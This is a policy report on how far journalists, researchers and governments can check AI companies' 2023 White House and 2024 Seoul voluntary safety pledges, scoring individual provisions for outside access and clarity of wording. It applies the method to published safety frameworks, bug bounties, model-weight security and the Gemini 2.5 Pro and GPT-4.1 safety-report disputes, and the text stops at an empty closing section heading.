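# Can outsiders check whether AI companies keep their 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul safety pledges?

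## What did the companies promise, and who could check?

The White House Voluntary AI Commitments of 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 are two sets of promises that AI companies made to governments about how they would test, protect and release their most capable models. The Biden administration obtained the first set, and the British and South Korean governments announced the second at a summit in Seoul. Neither is law and neither contains a penalty. Twenty-six companies have signed at least one set, and ten have signed both.

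No regulator enforces the promises, so the main pressure to keep them comes from people who might notice a breach. How much they can notice depends on exactly what the companies promised, which models the promises cover, and what information gets outside the companies.

### The White House commitments

Companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. The White House announced Apple's signature in July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*. The table summarizes the eight commitments in the July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*.

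| No. | What the companies promised | What they promised to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team their models, inside the company and with outside experts (red-teaming means deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously or fail) | Their red-teaming and safety procedures, in the reports under commitment 6 |
| 2 | Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | Nothing |
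| 3 | Invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and insiders | Nothing |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | Nothing |
| 5 | Develop watermarks or similar means of showing users that audio or images come from AI | Nothing |
| 6 | Report on what models can and cannot do, and on which uses suit them | A report for every significant new public release in scope |
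| 7 | Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | Nothing |
| 8 | Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Nothing |

Each of these headlines is followed by a paragraph of narrower promises. Commitment 3, for instance, includes limiting access to the weights to people whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats. Each of these narrower promises is a *provision*, which an observer would have to check separately. The distinction between commitments and provisions matters most when a commitment covers both public and internal acts. Under commitment 1, for example, anyone can look for the published red-teaming procedures, but the red-teaming itself happens inside the company.

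The companies that signed in September agreed to a slightly softer text. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) commits them to consider the listed dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, only where these are relevant to a model's capabilities and use. It also adds that red-teaming and information sharing are subject to privacy law and the companies' contracts. Each qualifier gives a company another legitimate reason not to act, so an outsider has to establish one more fact before calling the inaction a breach.

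Both versions are to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, but neither names anyone to decide when that has happened. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the voluntary commitments remained in place (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate White House pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

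### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments when the two host governments announced them on 21 May 2024. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

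AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text opens with the most concrete duty in either pledge, requiring each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. If a company later changes its approach, it must publish an update with reasons. Eight numbered paragraphs follow under three "outcomes".

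Outcome 1 concerns the management of risk. The companies will:

- I. assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- II. set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they mitigate it, and assess whether a model has crossed them;
- III. explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds;
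- IV. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
- V. keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Outcome 2 concerns accountability:

- VI. adhere to paragraphs I to V, and assign the roles and resources that this takes.

Outcome 3 concerns transparency:

- VII. be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, with exceptions;
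- VIII. explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The companies also affirm a list of "current best practices", which sits between the duty to publish and the numbered paragraphs and covers the eight White House topics in one clause each. Samsung and Mistral never signed the White House text, so they accepted those topics only in this less detailed form. For example, they agreed to report publicly on what their models can do, but not to publish a report with every significant release.

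In paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul pledge, companies mostly promise to write their own rules. Anyone judging whether a company has kept the pledge must therefore also read those rules, which may be no more precise than the pledge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve published frameworks and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether companies have kept them.

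### Which models count

The July 2023 commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. The CNAS (2023) commentary, from a Washington think tank, noted that this excludes new systems no better than GPT-4 and, it seems, narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most advanced model. This made sense for the new signatories, because under the July wording a company whose best model trailed the industry leader's would have promised almost nothing about its models. The Seoul text sets a third threshold, defining frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

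The same release can meet some of these thresholds but not others. If a company's best model yet equals the market leader's, only the September and Seoul wordings cover it. If it beats the company's earlier models but still trails the leader's, only the September wording covers it. Probably none of the three covers a smaller, cheaper version of the company's flagship, even if far more people use it.

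All this assumes that "current" in the July text means current at the time of release. The list of named models suggests instead that the threshold was fixed in July 2023, which would put almost everything the large developers now release in scope. The text doesn't settle the question, and Wang and colleagues avoided it by scoring each company on its flagship model as of the end of 2024.

Even with an agreed date, somebody has to decide what "overall more powerful" means, because neither White House text includes a measure. A model can lead in programming but lag in other areas. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its models. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. In a statement to TechCrunch, reproduced by AllSides (2025), a spokesperson said there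 was no report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That may well have been a fair description, but OpenAI made the judgement itself, and outsiders could contest it only after the release, with whatever tests they could run on the finished product.

Commitment 6 is also limited to "significant" and "public" releases, so a company that uses a powerful model internally for months doesn't have to report on it under that commitment. The Seoul text also covers training, but only "as appropriate". That phrase appears four times in the text's eight paragraphs, and each time the company in practice decides what is appropriate.

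### What the texts provide for checking

The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their commitments. When it announced the first round, the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that the government had created no mechanism to monitor the companies or inform the public.

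Outsiders are left with what the companies publish. Wang and colleagues treat commitment 6 as the only one under which companies agreed to make information public. That is slightly too strict, because commitment 1 also contains a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures, though only in the reports that commitment 6 requires. In the introduction to the July text, the White House describes a broader duty to test systems for biological, cybersecurity and societal risks and publish the results. But in the numbered text, companies promise to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that disclosure is responsible, so a company could withhold its most alarming result and still comply with the wording.

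Seoul paragraph VII is broader, since it covers the implementation of everything in paragraphs I to VI, but its exceptions are broad too. A company may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. These exceptions are reasonable. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights, for example, would help a thief. But the company decides when the exceptions apply, and it does not have to say that it has withheld anything. An outsider who finds no information on some point therefore cannot tell whether the company used a legitimate exception or broke its promise.

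A company can fulfil Paragraph VIII by stating that no outsider is involved, because the paragraph includes the words "if at all".

The most promising sentence for an outside checker is in a footnote to the word "thresholds" in paragraph II of the Seoul commitments: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The footnote doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment. If the company's own staff can, the company has arguably met the requirement, even if the public learns nothing. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that the commitments would bring transparency and accountability on the companies' plans. The Seoul text does make plans more public, but it gives outsiders much less information about whether a company carried them out.

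### Journalists, researchers and governments

Outside observers are journalists, researchers and governments that are not part of the company and see only the information that reaches them. Each group normally sees different information.

Journalists can examine published documents, released products, and whatever employees leak, and they can ask the companies questions. On the first anniversary of the White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment. Wang and colleagues report that six replied and Inflection did not. Such answers are useful, but they are the companies' own accounts of what they did.

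Researchers read the same documents more systematically and can test products once they are on sale. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents, considered only what companies had disclosed, and acknowledged that a company might keep a promise without publishing evidence of it. In May 2024, a commentator assessing the Seoul paragraphs in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* skipped V and VI as "too meta to evaluate" and found VII awkward to judge from public information alone.

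A few researchers get more access by invitation. Anthropic lists METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among its external evaluators, along with the British and American government institutes. The company says external evaluators use an API, so they send requests to the model without receiving a copy of it. Testers can learn a good deal about a model's behaviour this way, but little about who inside the company can copy its weights.

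In principle, governments can see the most. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes independent evaluation as a way to verify companies' claims about capabilities and safety. Under Seoul paragraph VII, companies should also give "trusted actors", including their home governments, the details they cannot make public. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what this might cover, such as the capability level a company expects of a new model, the location of the computing cluster, and the security measures around the training run. Journalists would not normally receive this information.

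But this kind of access is itself voluntary. Four leading developers agreed in 2023 to let the British institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In the United States, Wang and colleagues could credit only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government, based on the companies' agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

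The Seoul pledge defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain helped to broker the pledge, but by the list of countries in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, none of the sixteen original signatories has its headquarters there. The British government therefore has to rely on companies counting it among their other trusted actors.

Governments also don't have to share what they learn, so officials may be able to check a promise when outsiders can't. In August 2026 the White House met the leading AI companies to end confusion over the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the resulting rules would stay private.

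### Compliance, depth and outside verifiability

A company *complies* with a provision when it does what the provision requires, for whatever reason. The *depth* of a pledge is how far it requires a company to depart from what it would otherwise have done. *Outside verifiability* is how well an outside observer can independently establish whether a company kept a provision. An access score from 0 to 3 can express this.

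The promises that are easiest to check may not be the ones that most change what companies do. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen White House signatories report their models' capabilities, and anyone can read the reports. They also note that the market rewards such reporting anyway, so the promise probably changed little. Restricting access to model weights may cost a company money and slow its staff down every day, but a company could do this faithfully for years without journalists being able to confirm it.

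## How can a provision be scored for outside verifiability?

Neither pledge includes a measure of how checkable its promises are, so this report uses its own method and scores. The method splits each commitment into provisions, scores how much evidence about each provision reaches outsiders, and separately rates how precisely the text defines compliance.

The scores are for provisions, not companies. A provision gets the top score if outsiders could catch any breach of it, even if every signatory has broken it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used their 30 indicators to grade the companies.

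### Splitting a commitment into provisions

Many sentences in the two texts contain several promises. Seoul paragraph II, for example, commits companies to set out risk thresholds, which outsiders can see, and to assess whether a model has breached them, which outsiders can't see. A single score for the whole paragraph would fall between the two and describe neither, so the method splits such promises in two and scores each part.

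A provision is not split further when the same evidence would settle both halves. Alternatives also stay together. White House commitment 4, for example, lets a company choose between "bounty systems, contests, or prizes", and any one of them is enough. Statements of belief are not scored, because a company cannot keep or break them. Under commitment 1, for instance, companies "understand that robust red-teaming is essential".

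### The access score

Each provision gets an access score from 0 to 3.

| Score | Evidence available to the observer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company has never mentioned the subject, and nobody else has any information |
| 1 | Only the company's word, which the observer cannot test | A web page on which the company describes its internal security |
| 2 | Some independent evidence, but not enough for a 3 | Former employees' accounts of how the company tested its models |
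| 3 | Enough to establish both fulfilment and breach | A report that the company promised to publish by a certain date |

Journalists, researchers and governments get separate scores because the people who detect a breach are often not the ones who make it public. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) compares how international treaties handle detection and publicity. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty organisation sends inspectors. Most human rights bodies rarely do more than collect governments' self-reports, and in many environmental regimes campaign groups find and publicise violations.

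Some observers of AI companies can likewise check more than others. The British AI Security Institute must have known directly whether developers had given it early access to their models, while other outsiders depended on the Politico report that Computer Weekly cited.

The score reflects the evidence a group can normally obtain. A leak from one company is evidence about that company, but it raises the general score only if similar evidence appears regularly. If some governments have better access than others, the score is a range.

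### The sufficiency standard

The *sufficiency standard* is what would be enough to count as compliance under the text. It is scored clear if a fully informed observer could decide nearly every case, partial if the text supplies some criteria but leaves important ones open, and none if it supplies no usable criterion.

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework before the French summit sets a clear standard, at least for whether a company published one in time. The White House pledge of a "robust" programme against insider threats sets a partial standard. The programme must match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so an auditor can compare the two, but the pledge doesn't define "robust". The pledge in Seoul paragraph VI to assign "sufficient resources" sets no standard.

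Arms control has a long record of disputes in which one of these two things was missing. *Verification*, a 1985 SIPRI book by Allan Krass, lists several kinds of alleged treaty violation, including those that arise from differing interpretations of a provision. For example, the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19 missile, which the United States regarded as a "heavy missile" prohibited by their 1972 agreement. The Americans knew about the missile, but the two sides disagreed about what the rule meant. Krass separately lists cases in which the observer has too little information or misreads it. The probable example is each superpower's accusation that the other had broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The limit was precise, but each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from a distance.

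An AI promise can be hard to check because the relevant facts are hidden or because its wording is vague. A promise to restrict model weights to staff who need them is fairly clear, but outsiders can't see whether the company does so. Commitment 5 requires "robust" mechanisms for identifying AI-generated images. Researchers can measure how often a watermark survives cropping or compression, but the commitment doesn't say how often is enough. A combined score would rate both promises as mediocre and hide that the first needs better access and the second needs better drafting.

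To keep the ratings independent, a vague provision's access score has to measure only whether an observer could see all the relevant facts, whatever standard the observer then applied.

### Three asymmetries

A provision gets the top access score only if an outsider could show that a company broke it as well as that the company kept it, because the two often take very different evidence. Suppose a company promises to consult outside experts about a new model. One expert confirming the work would show that the company kept its promise, but if none comes forward, outsiders learn little, because any experts it consulted may have signed confidentiality agreements.

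A promise to do something at least once is usually easier to show kept than broken. The reverse is true of promises always or never to do something, because one counterexample proves a breach, while no number of days without one proves that the company has kept its word. The United States faced this difficulty with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. American inspectors could count the declared Soviet missiles and watch their destruction, but Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, conceded in a speech that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere on their territory. In the speech, preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee. The United States did not want to give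 Soviet inspectors the same right.

Outsiders can also see a one-off act more easily than continuing conduct. Oil tankers are unusually good evidence of this. International rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and separately required tankers to carry equipment that reduced the discharges. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) describes how states could enforce each rule. More than 50 miles from the coast, for example, a captain could discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and states relied on aircraft and naval patrols to catch offenders. Inspectors could check the equipment in any port.

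Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* reports that the equipment rule achieved much higher compliance, even though some of the equipment cost an extra $5 million per tanker. Mitchell credits credible sanctions as well as visibility, and states could detain a ship that lacked the equipment. The tanker case gives reason to expect that outsiders will notice a missing safety framework more easily than a neglected one. Because the AI pledges contain no sanctions, it is weaker evidence that companies will publish a framework in the first place.

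Ongoing conduct can still leave evidence in a predictable place. The tanker rules also capped the total amount of oil a tanker could discharge on each voyage. A tanker that arrived to load oil with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly washed more oil into the sea than the cap allowed, so inspectors could detect the breach without seeing it happen.

Conditional promises are even harder to check. In Seoul paragraph IV, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Until such a model exists, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that would keep this promise from one that would break it. Even then, the company assesses the risk itself, and if it keeps the promise, outsiders have no release to examine. The access score for a conditional provision therefore describes what observers could see if the condition arose, not whether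 it ever has.

### Example 1: running a bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In commitment 4, companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses in their AI systems, or to include these systems in an existing bug bounty.

A bounty works only if people outside the company know about it. Journalists can look for the programme's rules to see which products and flaws it covers. Researchers can also submit a flaw and see how the company responds, and government officials can do both. If nobody can find a programme and the company cannot point to one, that is good evidence of a breach. The provision scores 3 for all three groups. An invitation-only programme would be harder to find, but the company could name it and the invited researchers could confirm it exists.

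Outsiders would probably also notice if a programme existed only on paper, because a researcher who reports a serious flaw and hears nothing back has a reason to complain. Dai calls the victims of non-compliance potential "low-cost monitors" because they may discover a breach without being paid to look.

The sufficiency standard is clear but low. The text sets no minimum prize, so a company that offered $50 would arguably comply. A company could also add its chatbot to an existing bounty that pays for reports of stolen passwords but not of dangerous answers. The wording seems to allow this, because a company can include AI systems in an existing programme instead of choosing any of the other options.

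### Example 2: limiting staff access to model weights

One sentence in Commitment 3 promises both to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it and to have an insider-threat programme. Both promises are hidden from outsiders, but they count as two provisions because an auditor would need a list of access rights to check the first and evidence of how the company monitors its staff to check the second. We consider only the limit on access here.

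Journalists can ask a company whether it limits access to model weights to employees who need it for work, and they can read its security policy. They cannot see who has access, so the provision scores 1 for them. It also scores 1 for researchers, because testing a model's answers doesn't show which employees can copy its weights. Even a theft of the weights wouldn't show whether the company had kept the pledge, since the thief might have been an outsider or an employee who needed access for work.

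A government scores 1 if it receives only a confidential description of the company's security, because it is still relying on the company's account, however detailed. It scores 2 if its officials can examine access records or interview staff themselves. A score of 3 would require continuing access, because a company could change access permissions the day after an inspection.

The sufficiency standard barely qualifies as clear. An auditor with the list of access rights and the job descriptions could decide most cases. But the company writes the job descriptions, and a broadly worded one could justify access for almost anybody. A stricter reader might reasonably call the standard partial.

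### Earlier thinking about checkable promises

*Coming to Terms with Security* (UNIDIR and VERTIC, 2003) defines verification in arms control as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply. The access score concerns gathering the information, and the sufficiency standard concerns judging compliance.

Arms control treaties also protected the means of observation. SIPRI notes that several US-Soviet agreements prohibited each side from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites or deliberately concealing what the satellites were meant to observe. Neither AI pledge has an equivalent, and neither stops a company from binding its employees and outside testers to secrecy, even about whether it kept the pledge.

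Mitchell's later article *Sources of Transparency* (1998) examined openness in treaty regimes more generally, while Dai focused on who monitors and why. Dai's answer depends partly on whether victims can easily detect a breach. By that measure, AI companies' promises about their products are easier for outsiders to check. A user may notice that an image has no watermark, but the people whom stolen model weights might endanger cannot see how a company protects them.

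*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is the closest forerunner in AI. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and arguments, and it allows for different degrees of certainty. It also says that AI developers' claims are often too vague to assess with the limited public information. The two ratings assess these problems, vagueness and lack of access, separately. The paper proposes several remedies, including a bounty for finding bias and safety flaws. A bounty is easy to check and can also produce evidence about other promises, for example by showing that a company's own testing missed something obvious.

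*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more recent scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade the auditor's access directly. An audit at the lowest level typically lasts a few weeks and relies on API access to several versions of a model, plus limited non-public information. An audit at the next level takes months or longer and adds internal documents, samples of training logs and staff interviews. Most journalists and researchers would not reach even the lowest level. The levels measure confidence in a whole audit, so they cannot replace a score for each provision.

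### Weaknesses of the method

The scale is coarse, since a score of 2 can mean either a few remarks by former employees or a month of interviews and access records. The score also doesn't reflect how serious a breach would be or how soon outsiders would discover it. Nitze's test for the INF Treaty was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Krass likewise argued that adequate verification means detecting the significant violations, since no system can be guaranteed to find them all. By Nitze's test, a score of 3 means little if the evidence appears only after a dangerous model is in use.

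Totals and averages depend on how one splits the provisions. If a pledge has one visible promise that scores 3 and one hidden promise to test for five dangers that scores 1, the average is 2. If each danger counts as a separate provision, the average falls to about 1.3, although the companies have promised the same things. Splitting the visible promise instead would raise the average. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a non-compliant state may use verification to claim a "clean bill of health", and a company could do something similar by advertising a long list of easily checked promises. Any total should therefore be published with the list of provisions it covers.

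Scores can also change while the promise stays the same. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, but the treaty remained in place until the United States withdrew in August 2019. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the lack of inspections left the treaty vulnerable to violation. AI companies' promises could likewise become easier to check if a new law forces them to disclose more, or harder if a government testing agreement lapses. An access score therefore needs a date, and the scores here are for December 2026.

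## Which provisions can anyone check from published documents and released products?

Five provisions of the two pledges call for something the public can see: a safety framework, a report on each new model, an explanation of outsiders' role in assessing risk, a bounty programme, and marks on AI-generated images and audio. Anyone with a web browser and an account with the company can look for them. Looking usually shows whether a document exists and when it appeared, but not whether it is true and complete, so the table scores these two questions separately. Each score applies to journalists, researchers and governments alike unless the table lists separate ones.

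| Provision | Access score | Sufficiency standard |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the French summit (Seoul) | 3 | Clear on the date, partial on the content |
| Publish an update, with reasons, when the approach changes (Seoul) | 2 | Partial |
| Publish a report on every significant new public release in scope (White House 6) | 3 | Partial |
| Include the safety evaluations and adversarial test results in that report (White House 6) | 1 for journalists, 2 for researchers and governments | Partial |
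| Explain how outsiders take part, if at all (Seoul VIII) | 3 for whether an explanation exists, 1 to 2 for whether it is true | Partial |
| Offer a bounty, contest or prize, or add AI systems to an existing bounty (White House 4) | 3 | Clear but low |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images (White House 5) | 3 if the company publishes a detector, otherwise 2 | Partial |
| Develop a tool that recognises the company's own content (White House 5) | 2 | Partial |

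### Who published a safety framework?

The duty to publish a framework is the easiest in either pledge to check, because it had a deadline: the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced grades for the sixteen original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reports that The Midas Project's tracker found that six companies had met the pledge in full, four had met it in part and six had fallen short.

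These grades combine punctuality and quality. Meta is among the ten, but it published a framework around the time of the summit, so it presumably lost marks for content. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* only records whether each of the twenty signatories has published a framework. Their status in December 2025 was as follows.

| Status | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
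| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Borderline | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Not published | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |

Ten of the original sixteen had a framework by then, and ten had received full or partial credit from the tracker in February. They may not be the same ten, but the matching totals suggest that most companies either had published something by the deadline or still had nothing ten months later. The four newcomers joined only three days before the summit, and the Seoul text sets no separate deadline for them.

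Anthropic already had a published framework, so the deadline required nothing new from it. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit.

IBM and Samsung are hard to classify, though a reader could reasonably credit Samsung and not IBM. The Seoul text requires a framework "focused on severe risks". METR notes that IBM has summarized its existing AI governance practices, but describes the document as something other than a framework for managing severe risks, so it probably doesn't meet the requirement. Samsung's case is closer. METR notes that it has published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other gadget rather than in a data centre. A model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be among the most capable in the world, and the Seoul commitments concern only those models. Samsung could argue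 that it has no frontier models and therefore nothing more to write about, but that isn't fully convincing because every signatory promised a framework, with or without a frontier model.

None of this lowers the access score, because anyone can read both documents. The disagreement is over what the pledge requires, and it extends to companies METR does count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that only nine of the twelve published frameworks contain capability thresholds. Fourteen of the twenty signatories therefore qualify if IBM and Samsung are included, twelve by METR's count, and nine if capability thresholds are required. That last requirement may be too strict, since the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways.

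Publication is also weak evidence of quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) calculates that a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median score.

Outsiders can check the promise to publish updates by comparing each version of a framework with the next. Anthropic's framework, for example, had reached its ninth version by November 2026, and five of the nine date from that year. This provision scores 2 because outsiders can't see when a company changes its practice without updating the document.

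### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over a model report concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the missing report two weeks after the model's release. Nearly every step of the dispute can be dated from later accounts by TIME and the campaign group PauseAI (*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*).

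| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model, labelled "experimental", without a safety report |
| 2 April | A spokesperson tells *Fortune* that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, tells TechCrunch that the model has no report because the release is experimental, and that Google has already run safety tests |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after the release |
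| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document on specific evaluations, which mentions external testers without naming them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking the Seoul commitments |

White House commitment 6 required a report from Google if the release was significant, public and in scope. The release was plainly public, since Google had offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, days before Doshi described the release as experimental. The commitment has no exemption for experimental releases.

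Google had signed the July 2023 version, which covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier. The company had announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which more or less settled whether it was covered. Nolan and Kahn concluded that it was almost certainly in scope. Google could have replied that a lead on benchmarks doesn't make a model "overall more powerful", and nothing in the text would have ruled that out. But Google was advertising the model as its most intelligent, which would have made that argument awkward.

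Timing is harder to judge, because Commitment 6 requires a report for each release but sets no deadline. The commitment is meant to help users understand the systems they use, so a natural reading is that the report should come out with the system. Users had Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks before its report appeared. On a literal reading, however, a company that publishes eventually has complied. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Outsiders could establish the day each document appeared, but they couldn't prove that the delay breached the commitment's wording, even though it looks like a breach of its purpose.

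The content of the first card was also in dispute. Under Commitment 6, a report should include the results of adversarial testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and pointed out that it lacked these results. He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its tests or was holding back the results until the full launch. Google said it had tested the model before release. Readers couldn't tell from the card which account was right, which is why a report's completeness scores so much lower than its existence.

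Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also set out a policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available. This policy fits the commitment only if the short model cards count as reports in the meantime. If they don't, a new model in an existing family could be covered by the commitment but lack a proper report for months.

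### What the lawmakers could and couldn't show

The parliamentarians relied on the Seoul commitments, which are a weaker basis than the White House pledge for a complaint about a late report because they don't require a report for each release. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the parliamentarians asked Google in their letter to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, and to name the outside bodies that took part in testing. The first two requests would add terms that the Seoul text lacks, so they support the case for a new pledge more than the claim that Google broke the existing one.

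PauseAI, which published the letter, also argues that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I by publishing so late. But in paragraph I, companies promise to assess risks before deployment, so a company can assess a model in February and publish in April without breaking that promise.

The complaint under paragraph VIII, on the role of outsiders, is stronger. In April, Google didn't answer when *Fortune* asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model. The April update mentioned outside testers without naming them, and PauseAI says the reports that followed through June didn't name any either. Google told TIME only in August that it had shared the model with the British AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It added that the British institute had not received the model until after its release.

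The April document's mention of unnamed testers probably didn't satisfy paragraph VIII, since a reader couldn't tell whether governments were involved, and the paragraph lists governments first among the outsiders. The August answer came much closer. But paragraph VIII, like commitment 6, has no deadline, and it allows a company to give its explanation in an email to a reporter.

Naming testers also makes the company's explanation easier to check. An outsider can't check a statement that mentions only "third-party external testers", so it scores 1 for truth. If the company names the testers, a journalist can ask each of them whether and when it had the model, which raises the score to 2. The score goes no higher because testers may have agreed to keep the details confidential, and a list of names doesn't show how much influence their findings had.

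### Why GPT-4.1 had no report at all

GPT-4.1 raises the question of which models the pledges cover more directly, because OpenAI never intended to publish a safety report for it (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Kahn and Nolan explain that OpenAI didn't count GPT-4.1 as a frontier model because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

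The dates complicate that argument, because OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before it released o3 and o4-mini. The July 2023 clause compares a new model with "currently released models", so neither of the models in OpenAI's comparison counted when GPT-4.1 launched. OpenAI could still have pointed to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already released. If Google's claims for that model were right, GPT-4.1 was behind the industry frontier and OpenAI owed no report.

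If the clause instead refers to the frontier of July 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, then GPT-4.1 was almost certainly in scope and OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

So whether these undisputed facts amount to a breach depends on which frontier the text means, and more benchmarks would not settle that. The missing card also meant, as Kahn and Nolan point out, that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether certain risks from GPT-4.1 had passed the level at which the company would withhold a model. OpenAI's tests had found those risks to be below that level for GPT-4o, a less capable model.

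The case critics can make also depends on which pledge a company signed. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI had signed the White House commitments, so critics could cite the duty to report on each release. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, but it had signed only the Seoul text, so critics would have to rely on the general promise to report on capabilities and limitations. A company could plausibly claim to meet that promise with a launch post and a table of benchmark results.

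### The disputes of 2026

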